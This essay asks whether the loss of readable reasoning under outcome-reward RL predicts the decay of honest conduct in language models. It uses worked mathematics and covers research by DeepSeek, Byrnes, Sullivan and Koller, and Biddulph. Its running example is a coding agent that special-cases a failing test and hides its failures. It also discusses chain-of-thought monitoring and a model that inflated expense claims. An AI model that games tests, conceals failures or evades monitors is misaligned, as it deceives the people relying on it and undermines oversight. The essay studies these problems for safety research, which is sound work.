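# Does the loss of readable reasoning under outcome reward predict the erosion of moral conventions in language models?

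## The two habits and the argument that links them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. It learns to do this from text that people wrote. Along with vocabulary and grammar, it learns how people set out their reasoning and how they treat a reader, including how they apologise and admit mistakes. Since about 2024, developers have given their strongest models further training in which the model attempts a problem and a program checks the final result. This training has greatly improved the models' performance in mathematics and programming, but it has also made some models' written reasoning hard for a person to follow.

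AI safety researchers worry about the loss of readable reasoning because they read the reasoning to catch misconduct. A model's honesty about failure also comes largely from the same human text as its readable prose. If training on results alone can make the prose less readable, it may also make the model less honest about failure, and developers might then learn something about honesty by monitoring readability.

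### How developers make a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers make these models in stages. The Allen Institute for AI documented its own stages in unusual detail in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), releasing the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models along with the finished ones.

Olmo 3 was first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other documents. At each point in the text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more probable. The model then trains on another 100 billion tokens, which are richer in mathematics and code and in which the Olmo team deliberately included worked reasoning.

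Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same method as pretraining, but the model now learns to predict good responses to requests. For Olmo 3, these included synthetic examples with long passages of reasoning. Pretraining and SFT are both imitation learning, since the model learns to reproduce text that a person or another model wrote. The Olmo team then added preference tuning, which shows the model a better and a worse response to the same request and shifts it towards the better one.

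In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of copying examples. A grader scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that reasoning models came to rely on a different grader because a program can check the outcome in many reasoning tasks. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or a passed test. Training on it is often called RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

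Imitation takes up most of the training time. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, the larger Olmo 3 model needed about 47 days for pretraining and its extensions, and about nine for everything afterwards, including repeated runs to find good settings. But the length of a stage is a poor guide to its influence on conduct, and a short stage can change which of its learned habits a model displays.

The order of the stages also varies. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The company first trained the successor, R1, to imitate thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, a second round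 of SFT, and more reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, finds that the Chinese model family Qwen3 also went through imitation before reinforcement learning, and adds that at the frontier the two stages repeat in a loop. This complicates claims about decay, because a later round of SFT can restore a habit that reinforcement learning had weakened.

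### What the reward depends on

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes to work through a problem before giving its answer. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero is the clearest example of outcome reward applied to a model that reasons this way. DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one. For programming, a compiler ran the code against a fixed set of tests. The model earned a second reward, weighted equally with the one for correctness, for putting the markers in place. DeepSeek deliberately left the words between the reasoning markers unscored, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model.

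This training still changes the chain of thought. For each question, R1-Zero wrote sixteen attempts, and the training program raised the probability of the full text, including the working, of those that scored above the group's average. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain of thought to the activations inside the network, because no grader supervises either directly but training shapes both through their contribution to a highly rewarded answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the process as a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for getting a high-reward answer. Outcome reward therefore selects among chains of thought without evaluating them. Whatever helped produce the answer becomes more common, and so does whatever else happened to be in the same attempt.

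Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's working is readable. First, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it must write a token, so any long sequence of steps has to pass through the text. The text therefore serves as a working memory, but for that purpose the text need not be in English. Second, pretraining leaves the model with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do, which is why the text is in English.

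Readability is how easily a person can follow the text, and a readable chain of thought may still misreport how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers cut half of the reasoning and performance barely fell, which suggests that much of the text contributed little to the answers. A model could therefore stop reporting its reasoning honestly while still writing readable English.

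Few commercial models are trained as purely on outcomes as R1-Zero was. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in a single language, and its harmlessness grader judged the whole response, including the reasoning. Reasoning can also reach a grader by accident, which *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists among the current worries about reasoning text. Outcome reward itself ignores the chain of thought, but other parts of a model's training can affect it directly.

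### A coding agent that admits a failure

As an example of moral conduct, suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to repair faulty software until all twelve of its tests pass. The agent gets eleven to pass. In its final message, it reports the eleven and says plainly that it could not get the last one to pass.

Models can learn this behaviour without anyone building it in as a rule, because programmers often write such sentences in bug reports and notes to colleagues, and pretraining contains a great many of them. The demonstrations used in SFT can supply more. The admission is thus a moral convention in the sense that it is a way of acting, copied from human text, that people keep to for moral reasons. People admit a failed test because hiding it would harm the colleague who relies on the code, and because they would be ashamed to be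 caught hiding it.

Suppose the agent now trains on outcome reward, with one point if all twelve tests pass and nothing otherwise. If the attempt fails, an honest admission and a false claim of success both score nothing, because the grader runs the tests and ignores the message. This reward neither favors nor penalizes honesty about the failure, and the same is true of clear English in the chain of thought.

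The agent can instead write code that recognises the input of the twelfth test and returns the expected value, without repairing anything. All twelve tests then pass and the attempt earns its point. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a route that the designers did not intend. Refusing to cheat on a test is also a moral convention, and here an agent that refuses loses a point. Cheating also leaves the agent with no failure to admit, since the results show every test passing. A habit that the reward neither favours nor penalises can therefore disappear because the reward penalises a related habit.

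### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the argument from readable reasoning to moral conduct runs as follows.

1. Models acquire both habits, readable reasoning and moral conventions, by imitating human text.
2. Outcome reward pays for neither habit.
3. In some models with long training on outcome reward, readable reasoning has decayed.
4. Therefore moral conventions should decay too, as training on outcome reward goes on.

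The conclusion follows only if readable reasoning decayed *because* nothing rewarded it, and the premises don't include that claim. If it decayed for some other reason, the lack of reward for moral conventions gives no grounds to expect that they will erode too.

The claim that both habits come from pretraining is correct but incomplete. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, so any readable English it started with came from pretraining. Moral conduct usually has another source as well. For R1, DeepSeek built a safety grader from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and used it in the last stage of reinforcement learning. Developers often train conduct directly in this way but mostly don't do the same for the chain of thought, so moral conduct often enters a long run of outcome training with direct training that readable reasoning lacks.

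The phrase "pays for neither" covers two different situations in the coding agent example. Honestly reporting a failed test doesn't affect the reward. Leaving a cheatable test alone lowers it, because the agent forgoes a point that cheating would earn. Neither habit is rewarded, but we can't infer what will happen to a habit that the reward discourages from what happens to one that it doesn't affect.

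Reasoning does become less readable, but not equally across models. According to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, R1, R1-Zero and the Qwen reasoning model QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters in their reasoning, while Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible. The affected models returned to fully coherent prose in their final responses. This weakens a simple reading of the argument, because the coding agent's admission belongs to the final response, the part that stayed coherent in these models.

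### Two claims by Steven Byrnes

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, stated both halves of this argument in a 2026 post but did not infer one from the other. He argues that language models still owe far more of their ability to imitation than to RLVR, and he cites the readability of their reasoning as evidence. He reasons that imitating human text must produce readable reasoning, whereas under reinforcement learning the chain of thought is mostly irrelevant to the reward, so nothing keeps it readable and it should become less legible and more optimised. Current models' chains of thought are still far from random tokens, which Byrnes takes as a sign that RLVR has had limited influence on them so far.

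Byrnes's claim about conduct comes later in the post and has a different basis. He argues that reinforcement learning trains models to pursue a high score by any available means, so abilities built that way come with ruthlessness. In his view, imitation produces the human range of conduct, which has its faults but is much milder. Language models get some niceness from imitation, and they lose more of it as developers apply more RLVR. Byrnes says it is unclear how fast this happens, and he accepts that developers have ways to limit the damage.

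He had first made the claim about dilution in June 2025, in section 2.3.5 of *Foom & Doom 2*, with three pie charts that he called an oversimplified sketch. Each chart divides a model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and incoherent or grumpy behaviour. After pretraining, lasting niceness far outweighs the treacherous kind, because people who write kindly on the internet seldom turn on their readers when circumstances change. Training on human preferences then removes most of the incoherent or grumpy behaviour but doesn't change the ratio of lasting to treacherous niceness, since the two look identical to a grader. RLVR selects for success at tasks by whatever means work, and in the last chart the treacherous share has grown at the expense of the rest.

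Byrnes based that last chart partly on general argument and partly on anecdotal reports from users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. The chart is a conjecture, and he did not measure the slices. He also described an "exchange rate" between the competence models gain and the niceness they lose. Early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating, so fixing those bugs should improve the rate. He did not know whether models could gain competence without losing any niceness.

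*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* takes the idea much further (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability). Byrnes imagines an AI that keeps learning inside a closed box for what would feel like centuries. Something must decide which of its new ideas to keep, and he argues that only testing their consequences can do this without accumulating errors. The influence of pretraining would then dwindle to nothing. This claim concerns open-ended learning over a very long time, so a skeptic about present-day RLVR could accept it.

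According to both claims, the traces of imitation fade as reinforcement learning grows relative to imitation, but the mechanisms differ. Byrnes's main explanation for unreadable reasoning is that no reward keeps it readable, whereas niceness fades because training drives the model hard towards a reward. Either change could therefore happen without the other. If no trick could pass the coding agent's tests, its chain of thought would be as free to drift as before, but cheating would earn nothing. If the tests were badly built, the agent might learn to cheat within a short run and still write perfectly clear English.

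### Three routes by which a habit can change

Behind the single word "decay" there are at least three processes, and either habit could be subject to any of them.

**Undirected drift** is change in a habit that the reward neither favours nor penalises, caused by chance in sampling. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) compares it to the speech of people cut off on an island for four centuries, which will change without becoming any better suited to the island. The essay also describes a related mechanism. Because training rewards a successful attempt as a whole, a model that stumbles and repeats a word during one becomes slightly more likely to repeat it again, much as an athlete who wins in red socks wears them to every important match thereafter. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* offers a similar explanation for the odd wording of OpenAI's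 o3 model, which wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that repeating a word could be efficient. Nothing had rewarded the model for keeping to a human style. Under undirected drift, the coding agent's reports of failure would change unpredictably, becoming vaguer in one training run and perhaps blunter in the next.

**Contrary pressure** is change in a habit because dropping it raises the reward. The cheated test is a clear example. Readable English may also be under contrary pressure, if a model can reach more correct answers by reasoning in a private shorthand. 1a3orn offers this as one of six possible causes of strange reasoning and suggests a way to tell it from drift. If drift alone produced the new wording, making the model write ordinary language should not lower its performance. DeepSeek found that its reward for keeping to one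 language slightly lowered R1's performance, so 1a3orn concludes that drift is probably not the complete explanation. The effect was small and concerned only language mixing, which is one form of unreadability. It still bears on the argument in premises, since it suggests that readable reasoning, too, may have been lost partly because it lowered performance.

**Spillover** is a change in a habit caused by training on something else that alters weights both share. In a case Korbak and colleagues describe, a developer rewards final responses for looking good to a grader, and the chain of thought may come to look good too because the same network writes both. Spillover can protect a habit as well as damage it, and it might help explain why reasoning stays readable in models whose final responses are heavily trained to look good. Spillover could also damage conduct. An agent that has learned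 to cheat on programming tests might become less candid when it summarises a contract, even though no reward was ever based on its summaries. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of misconduct leads to misconduct of many kinds.

These routes can combine. 1a3orn suggests that a strange phrase might begin as an accident and later prove useful, and the reward would then begin to favour it. A coding agent might also special-case a test for the first time by chance during sampling, and once this was rewarded, contrary pressure would reinforce it.

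### What "a model for" could mean

Calling the loss of readable reasoning a model for the erosion of moral conventions can mean any of three claims, and each requires different evidence.

The strongest reading is that the two losses have the same cause. The process that makes a chain of thought hard to read would then also make the coding agent stop admitting failures, and a remedy aimed at that process should help with both. Byrnes's two claims do not support this reading, since he gives the losses different mechanisms. It would become more plausible if contrary pressure turned out to cause both, or if damage to one habit regularly damaged the other.

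A weaker claim is that the two habits show the same visible pattern. Both might weaken as RLVR increases, and in roughly the same models, but for unconnected reasons. The pattern can still be useful for rough forecasts while developers keep training the same way. Those forecasts would fail once developers made a change that affects only one habit, such as closing the loopholes in their tests.

The last possibility is early warning, where a fall in readability comes before a fall in honest conduct and makes it more likely. The two declines need not share a cause, because readable English might degrade sooner under the same amount of training. False alarms must also be rare. A developer who saw R1-Zero mix English and Chinese and inferred that dishonesty would follow would need past cases where a loss of readability came before dishonesty.

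Developers also use readable reasoning to catch misconduct. Korbak and colleagues cite models that announced in their reasoning that they were about to hack or sabotage a task. If a coding agent's reasoning becomes unreadable, its cheating on tests will be harder to catch, and therefore more dangerous, even if it cheats no more often than before. This connection is easy to confuse with early warning, which would mean that the loss of readable reasoning predicts more misconduct.

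## What outcome reward permits and what it pushes towards: the mathematics

The argument in premises moves from "this habit does not increase outcome reward" to "this habit will decay". Whether that step holds depends partly on how a training program changes a model's weights, which we can calculate for a simple habit.

### A habit that the reward ignores

When one test has failed and the coding agent is about to write its final message, it admits the failure with probability p and otherwise hides it. The calculation is easier with the log-odds, θ = ln(p / (1 − p)), because a network produces its probabilities from scores on that scale. At p = 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1 and θ is about 2.94.

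The policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning for language models, makes each choice in an attempt more probable if the attempt scored well and less probable if it scored badly. Let A be the attempt's advantage, meaning its score compared with the average of its group. Let k be 1 if the agent admitted the failure and 0 if it hid it, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One attempt then changes the log-odds by

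Δθ = η × A × (k − p)

The factor (k − p) is the slope of the log-probability of whichever choice the agent made. Averaging over both choices gives

average Δθ = η × p(1 − p) × (A for admitting − A for hiding)

If the grader ignores the message, both kinds of attempt have the same average advantage, and the average change in the log-odds is zero. At p = 0.95, a message that hides the failure moves the log-odds nineteen times as far as an admission does, in the opposite direction, but occurs only a nineteenth as often, so the two effects cancel on average.

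Even when the average step is zero, the log-odds take an undirected random walk, because each batch of attempts contains by chance a few more or a few fewer lucky concealments than expected. The variance of a step is η² × (average of A²) × p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0475 at p = 0.95 but only 0.000999 at p = 0.999, which is about 48 times smaller, so the typical step is about seven times shorter. If the base model almost never breaks a convention, training has almost no breaches to reinforce by accident. Steps are also small when p is near zero, so a convention that has nearly vanished will rarely come back by luck.

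This scaling holds for the plain policy gradient, but other update rules behave differently. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed rewards decided by a coin flip. Their idealised update divides each token's advantage by the token's current probability. The average change is still zero, but the variance of a step is now proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), so the habit kept 99.9% of the time takes the larger steps. They also calculated that, in a choice between two options, random rewards on average make the model more decided when the likelier option has a probability below 0.824, and less decided above that. Random rewards therefore tend to make the model slightly less decided about a convention it keeps 95% of the time.

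Small details of the training method can reverse even this. When Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on coin-flip rewards, its outputs grew more varied, but they grew less varied when the training included clipping, a standard cap on how far one update may change a token's probability. The calculation therefore supports only the modest claim that a reward that ignores a habit does not, on average, push the habit's log-odds up or down. How far the habit drifts depends on the training method.

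### When equal reward still favours one option

The zero average also depends on treating the message as a separate choice, made after the code has passed or failed. The result changes when a habit is tied to how the model reaches its answer.

Suppose a model answers a question by one correct method 40% of the time, by another correct method 20% of the time, and wrongly the remaining 40%. A correct answer gets one point and a wrong answer gets none, so the average reward is 0.6. The policy gradient changes each option's underlying score by η × its probability × (its reward − the average reward), where η is the learning rate. The more common correct method's score rises by 0.16η and the rarer one's by 0.08η. Although both methods get the same reward, the gap between their scores keeps widening until the model stops giving wrong answers.

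d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this effect on problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two neighbours match. Their checking program recorded which solution the model had found as well as whether it was correct. They trained the model Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of RLVR on five kinds of problem, and in 14 of the 15 combinations its correct answers became less varied. Before training it could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After one of the three methods, that number was as low as 22. Their analysis puts the cause in the sampling, since a reward of one or zero has no preference for a narrow range of answers. It also explains why the loss is hard to undo: a solution that has become rare seldom appears in an attempt, so it contributes almost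 nothing to the next update. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) describes a similar pull at the level of single tokens, where rewarded and penalised attempts alike push probability towards the word that was already likeliest.

This is mildly encouraging for moral conventions. If the base model admits failures 95% of the time, a process that amplifies behaviour that starts out more common should entrench admission. But readable English also dominates the base model's reasoning, and in some models it decayed anyway, which counts against the idea that readability was lost merely because nothing rewarded it.

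Readable prose consists of thousands of word choices, many of them close to ties. A model might be almost equally likely to begin a line with "so", "thus" or "hence", and amplifying tiny early leads in a thousand such choices could produce a very odd dialect. Admitting a failed test is a single choice in which one option starts out much more likely than the other. If readability decayed because small leads were amplified in many near-ties, its decay is poor evidence that a habit like admitting failed tests will erode too.

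### Shared weights

So far the agent's honesty has had a dial of its own. In a real network it shares weights with everything else the agent writes, which makes spillover possible. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a compact formula for it. Every text has a direction in which a small change to the weights would raise its log-probability fastest. If training reinforces text j with advantage A, the log-probability of another text i changes by about

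η × A × K

where K is the inner product of the two texts' directions. If K is positive, reinforcing one text makes the other more likely as well. If K is negative, it makes the other less likely, and if K is near zero the two are independent for the moment. Huang and colleagues calculated K for correct solutions to mathematics problems written by a Qwen model. Solutions that used the same method strengthened each other far more than solutions that used different methods, which had weakly positive or negative values.

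When the grader ignores the agent's message, the words of the message add nothing to the average update, even with shared weights, but the words of the code do because the code determines the score. If the weight changes that make the model more likely to "special-case the failing test" overlap with those that make it more likely to "hide a failure", rewarding the cheat makes concealment more likely even in attempts where no cheat took place. The mathematics doesn't determine the sign or size of that overlap, so it has to be measured in experiments.

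Two papers on problem-solving suggest that such side effects are common. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), models trained with RLVR tend to apply strategies from problems they solve easily to other problems, and lose earlier behaviours as they do so. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that in an idealised model whose strategies serve many prompts at once, any update that raises average success after the strategies have specialised must lower success on some prompt.

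A steady push also moves a habit much further than random drift does over many steps. Ten thousand random steps of equal size typically leave a habit about a hundred steps from where it began, while the same number in one direction move it the full ten thousand. Over a long training run, a weak but consistent overlap between cheating and concealment could therefore have a larger effect than all the random drift combined.

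### What a KL penalty would hold in place

Developers can restrain all of this with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximises the average reward minus b times the divergence, where b is the strength of the penalty.

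This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward / b), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula is much older than language models. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out, physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution. For a yes/no habit, with attempts that are otherwise alike, it reduces to

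new odds = old odds × exp((reward for keeping − reward for breaking) / b)

If keeping and breaking the habit earn the same reward, the exponential equals one and the habit stays at 95% for any value of b. So at the optimum, no habit decays just because keeping it earns no extra reward.

Now suppose the habit is leaving cheatable tests alone. The base model does so 95% of the time, and cheating earns 0.05 points more on average, perhaps because it turns one failure in twenty into a pass. With b = 0.1, the odds of leaving the test alone, initially 19 to 1, are multiplied by exp(−0.5), and the habit falls to 92%. With b = 0.01, they are multiplied by exp(−5), and it falls to 11%. The difference comes entirely from the strength of the penalty, since the base model and the extra reward for cheating are the same in both cases.

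Suppose the developer adds a grader that catches a share q of the breaches and deducts one point for each one it catches. Cheating then scores 0.05 − q more on average than not cheating, so it scores higher only if the grader catches fewer than 5% of breaches.

| Breaches caught | Net gain from cheating | Habit at b = 0.1 | Habit at b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.05 | 92.0% | 11.3% |
| 4% | +0.01 | 94.5% | 87.5% |
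| 5% | 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 6% | −0.01 | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | −0.05 | 96.9% | 99.96% |

A grader that misses nine breaches in ten can thus make the habit stronger than it was in the base model. The outcome depends on whether the expected deduction exceeds the expected gain, and a weak KL penalty makes it very sensitive to that comparison. False alarms raise the catch rate needed to break even, to 8% of breaches if the grader also docks a point from 3% of honest attempts. The calculation also assumes that all breaches are equally easy to catch. If the model can distinguish the cheats that the grader misses, the catch rate for those will be near zero, and the top row of the table applies.

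Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed penalty, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once the reward gap between it and the next best is large enough relative to b. Real training may also miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when b is small and the network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, training tends to settle on a handful of valid outputs and lose the variety of the base model. A convention might then not stay at 95%, even when following it earns the same reward as breaking it.

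The literature is divided on whether current recipes keep the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most practical methods include one. A few months later, *SAGE* (2026) listed several recent recipes that remove it, replace it with another measure, or change its strength on a schedule. Chen and colleagues set it to zero in their coin-flip runs, and *Learning on the Job* (2025) also trained without it. We therefore can't safely assume that a given model had this protection. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without the penalty, every distribution over correct responses is equally optimal. By that standard, an agent that passes its tests is equally good whether it is honest or lies about how it passed them.

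Where developers do keep the KL penalty, it protects readable reasoning more than it protects the moral convention, because the divergence is summed over every token in a response. Abandoning the convention adds at most ln 20, or about 3 units, to the divergence, because the base model already breaks it one time in twenty. Changing a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens by 0.1 units per token adds 100. At b = 0.01, the penalties are 0.03 points and 1 point, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If the training program averages the divergence over tokens instead of summing it, both penalties shrink by the same factor. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a related result for its own training method, in which the penalty for letting the reasoning collapse grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length. A model trained with a KL penalty could therefore learn to cheat while still writing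 plain English, in which case any loss of readable reasoning would come too late to serve as an early warning.

### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller (October 2026) gave the first formal proofs that outcome reward allows readable reasoning to decay, in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. Language drift occurs when a model's wording, or what its words mean, moves away from ordinary human language. Sullivan and Koller treat a model as a probability distribution over pairs of a chain of thought and an answer, given a prompt. They also assume a fixed distribution of the pairs that people would write. A model's drift is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, averaged over prompts. Roughly, it measures how improbable human-written text is under the model.

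Sullivan and Koller represent an RLVR run as any sequence of checkpoints (saved versions of the model) whose average reward never falls. An SFT run is any sequence whose fit to its training examples never gets worse. They assume that people, the training examples and the starting model all give every possible text at least some small probability. They then prove three theorems:

1. Under RLVR, drift has no upper limit. For any starting model, task and degree of drift, some permitted run exceeds it.
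2. Under SFT, drift has a finite upper limit, which depends on the training examples and the starting model.
3. However much drift one allows, allowing some larger amount makes a higher reward attainable.

The proof of Theorem 1 blends the starting model with a second model, which always writes the chain of thought that people would find least likely and then gives the best answer. The blend's reward is a weighted average of the two models' rewards, so it never falls below the starting model's. As the blend gives the second model more and more weight, every other chain of thought becomes vanishingly rare, including all the ones that people write, and the divergence grows without limit. Sullivan and Koller need only two checkpoints for this, the starting model and one blend, so the "run" in the proof is a single step.

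Theorem 2 holds because the SFT examples contain chains of thought, so a model that stopped writing such text would fit the examples worse. The limit can still be very high if the examples are far from ordinary language.

### The same proof applied to conduct

The proof of Theorem 1 also works if the unrewarded text is the coding agent's final message instead of a chain of thought, and the grader runs the tests without reading the message. As before, we blend the starting model with a second model, here one that writes the best available code and always conceals its failures. As the second model's share grows, the reward never falls, admissions of failure become vanishingly rare, and the agent's conduct diverges without limit from that of programmers who sometimes admit their failures. The same argument applies to any conduct that doesn't affect the score. Theorem 2 also carries over, provided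 that the demonstrations include that conduct.

So the first two theorems treat readable reasoning and unrewarded moral conventions exactly alike. This seems to give the argument in premises the strongest formal support it could have, but the proof works equally well in the other direction. If the model blended in is one that admits *every* failure, the reward again never falls. A rising reward is therefore compatible with any degree of honesty, from perfect honesty to perfect dishonesty.

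The measure of drift would not even distinguish an agent that admits every failure from one that admits none. If programmers admit 95% of their failures, both agents give zero probability to something people do, so the divergence is infinite for both. It would also be infinite for a model that always wrote the same clear textbook solution, because people write many different solutions. The measure counts all human text that the model no longer produces, including text that is no loss.

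Theorem 1 therefore shows that outcome reward permits drift. It covers every sequence of checkpoints in which the reward does not fall, and gradient training produces only a tiny and unusual selection of these. Training takes small steps from the current model rather than leaping to one that writes the least human text possible. For a habit that doesn't affect the reward, those steps have no average direction unless something else supplies one. Sullivan and Koller accept this, writing that RLVR provides a setting in which drift can arise but does not in itself cause it. They cite RL's Razor, the principle from Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning prefers solutions close to the base model. Their narrower hypothesis is that drift should appear when a task is new to the model, so that training has to discover behaviour the base model does not already have. Their experiments with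 small models lend this some support.

Informal versions of the argument run into the same difficulty. In an essay on how models might drift into misalignment, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises the objection that its own argument is suspiciously general. Outcome reward on programming tasks does not depend on many things, including the spelling of final messages, the model's knowledge of geography and its manners towards a customer. If models lost everything that reward did not depend on, all of these should have gone by now, and a model after long RLVR would be useless for anything except passing tests. Anyone who predicts that honesty in particular will decay has to explain why it is more vulnerable than spelling. One possible answer is that lying sometimes earns reward, while misspelling almost never does. Another is that rewarded cheating spills over into other kinds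 of dishonesty.

### Does readability cost reward?

Theorem 3 links higher reward to greater drift, which is a stronger claim than that outcome reward permits drift. Sullivan and Koller conclude from it that developers cannot keep chains of thought readable without limiting performance on the hardest tasks.

The proof does not support that. The policy with the highest reward always gives the best answer to each question, so it gives every other answer a probability of zero. People sometimes make mistakes and give one of those other answers, and a single such answer is enough to make the divergence infinite. The theorem would therefore hold even if the chain of thought were word for word what people write.

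The divergence can also be small. If people get a question wrong one time in ten, and a model reasons exactly as they do but errs only once in a hundred attempts, the divergence is about 0.14. At one error in a million, it is still only about 1.06. It goes to infinity as the model's error rate approaches zero, but so slowly that the theorem puts no practical limit on how well a readable model can perform. Sullivan and Koller note that they have not established how steep the trade-off is, and they have not yet tested Theorem 3 by experiment.

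They concede that the drift can be entirely in the answers, but argue that this would still be language drift. On a problem that defeats most people, human chains of thought mostly lead to wrong answers, so a model that wrote those same chains and then gave the right answer would be using the words to mean something else. That fairly describes a model that writes each chain of thought as often as people do. But a model could instead write more of the sound reasoning that people rarely produce. Many mathematicians can follow a difficult proof that few could have found. A model that wrote such proofs every time would have drifted a long way by the definition, even though a reader could still check every line.

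The evidence for a trade-off between readability and reward therefore comes from experiments. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's language reward, which slightly reduced R1's performance, but they doubt that mixing languages counts as drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too.

### Text left over from training

Another mechanism lies between undirected drift and contrary pressure. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that much of a trained model's chain of thought doesn't help it reach the answer, and is there because similar text accompanied success earlier in training. He compares this text to a vestigial organ, which remains after it has lost its function.

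Biddulph's main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications, trained on a reward that follows a hidden rule such as "approve only Canadians". After training, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time while writing out its reasoning. At Biddulph's request, the researcher Andy Arditi had the model answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the network had mostly learned to apply the rule internally, and he attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing would score about 50%, the model lost roughly a third to a half of its advantage over guessing without the written reasoning, so some of that text may have helped it apply the rule.

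Training first reinforces such text because it rewards a successful attempt as a whole, including remarks that did not contribute to the success. Over many attempts the effects of chance average out, leaving text that changed what the model wrote next. Another of Biddulph's examples fits this account. When the hidden rule favoured applicants with a *negative* net income, training reinforced reasoning that ignored income or played it down. This reasoning keeps the model from the natural mistake of approving people with healthy finances, but does not help it apply the rule. Once the network has learned the rule internally, the text neither helps nor hurts, and it stays because nothing removes it.

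Commenters on the post raised two limits. First, many tasks are too long to solve without writing intermediate steps, so some of the text must remain useful. Biddulph agrees, but expects that a model might learn to do five steps at a time internally while still writing them all out. Second, a length penalty would remove surplus text, which Biddulph accepts is probably true. Such a penalty would discourage wordiness, but if it counted the tokens of the final message, it would also discourage a long and candid account of a failure.

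The order of the text matters for moral conduct. The coding agent's final message comes after everything the grader examines, so it cannot affect the score, and outcome reward can change it only by chance or by spillover. A moral objection in the chain of thought comes earlier. If the agent writes "special-casing this input would be cheating", it becomes less likely to cheat, so where cheating raises the score, attempts that contain the remark score lower and training will suppress it. But if the agent learns to cheat regardless of what it has written, the remark stops affecting the score and can remain. One commenter on Biddulph's post described a similar result. They trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding larger payouts and penalising open plans to lie. The model came to inflate its claims consistently after entirely innocent reasoning, and it continued to do so when they deleted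 the reasoning.

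## How readable the reasoning of released models is

Outcome reward can let a chain of thought drift away from readable language without forcing it to, so the claim that reasoning has become less readable has to be checked against what models write. Anyone can read the reasoning of an openly released model, and some developers publish samples from closed ones. But outsiders seldom know how these models were trained, and in one influential study much of the gibberish probably came from a badly configured server.

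### Mixed languages at DeepSeek

The clearest case is R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek did not score that reasoning during training. *DeepSeek-R1* traces the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. The model can write most steps of an argument in either of these two, and a reward based only on the answer favours neither.

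DeepSeek tested its remedy, a reward for keeping to one language, on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, about a hundredth the size of R1. The model had already been trained to imitate reasoning examples prepared for R1. Over some 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it mixed languages more and more without the language reward, but its use of language stayed consistent with it. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same either way, but the score on a coding test was slightly lower with the reward. The experiment also shows that a model can start mixing languages even after being trained to imitate cleaner text.

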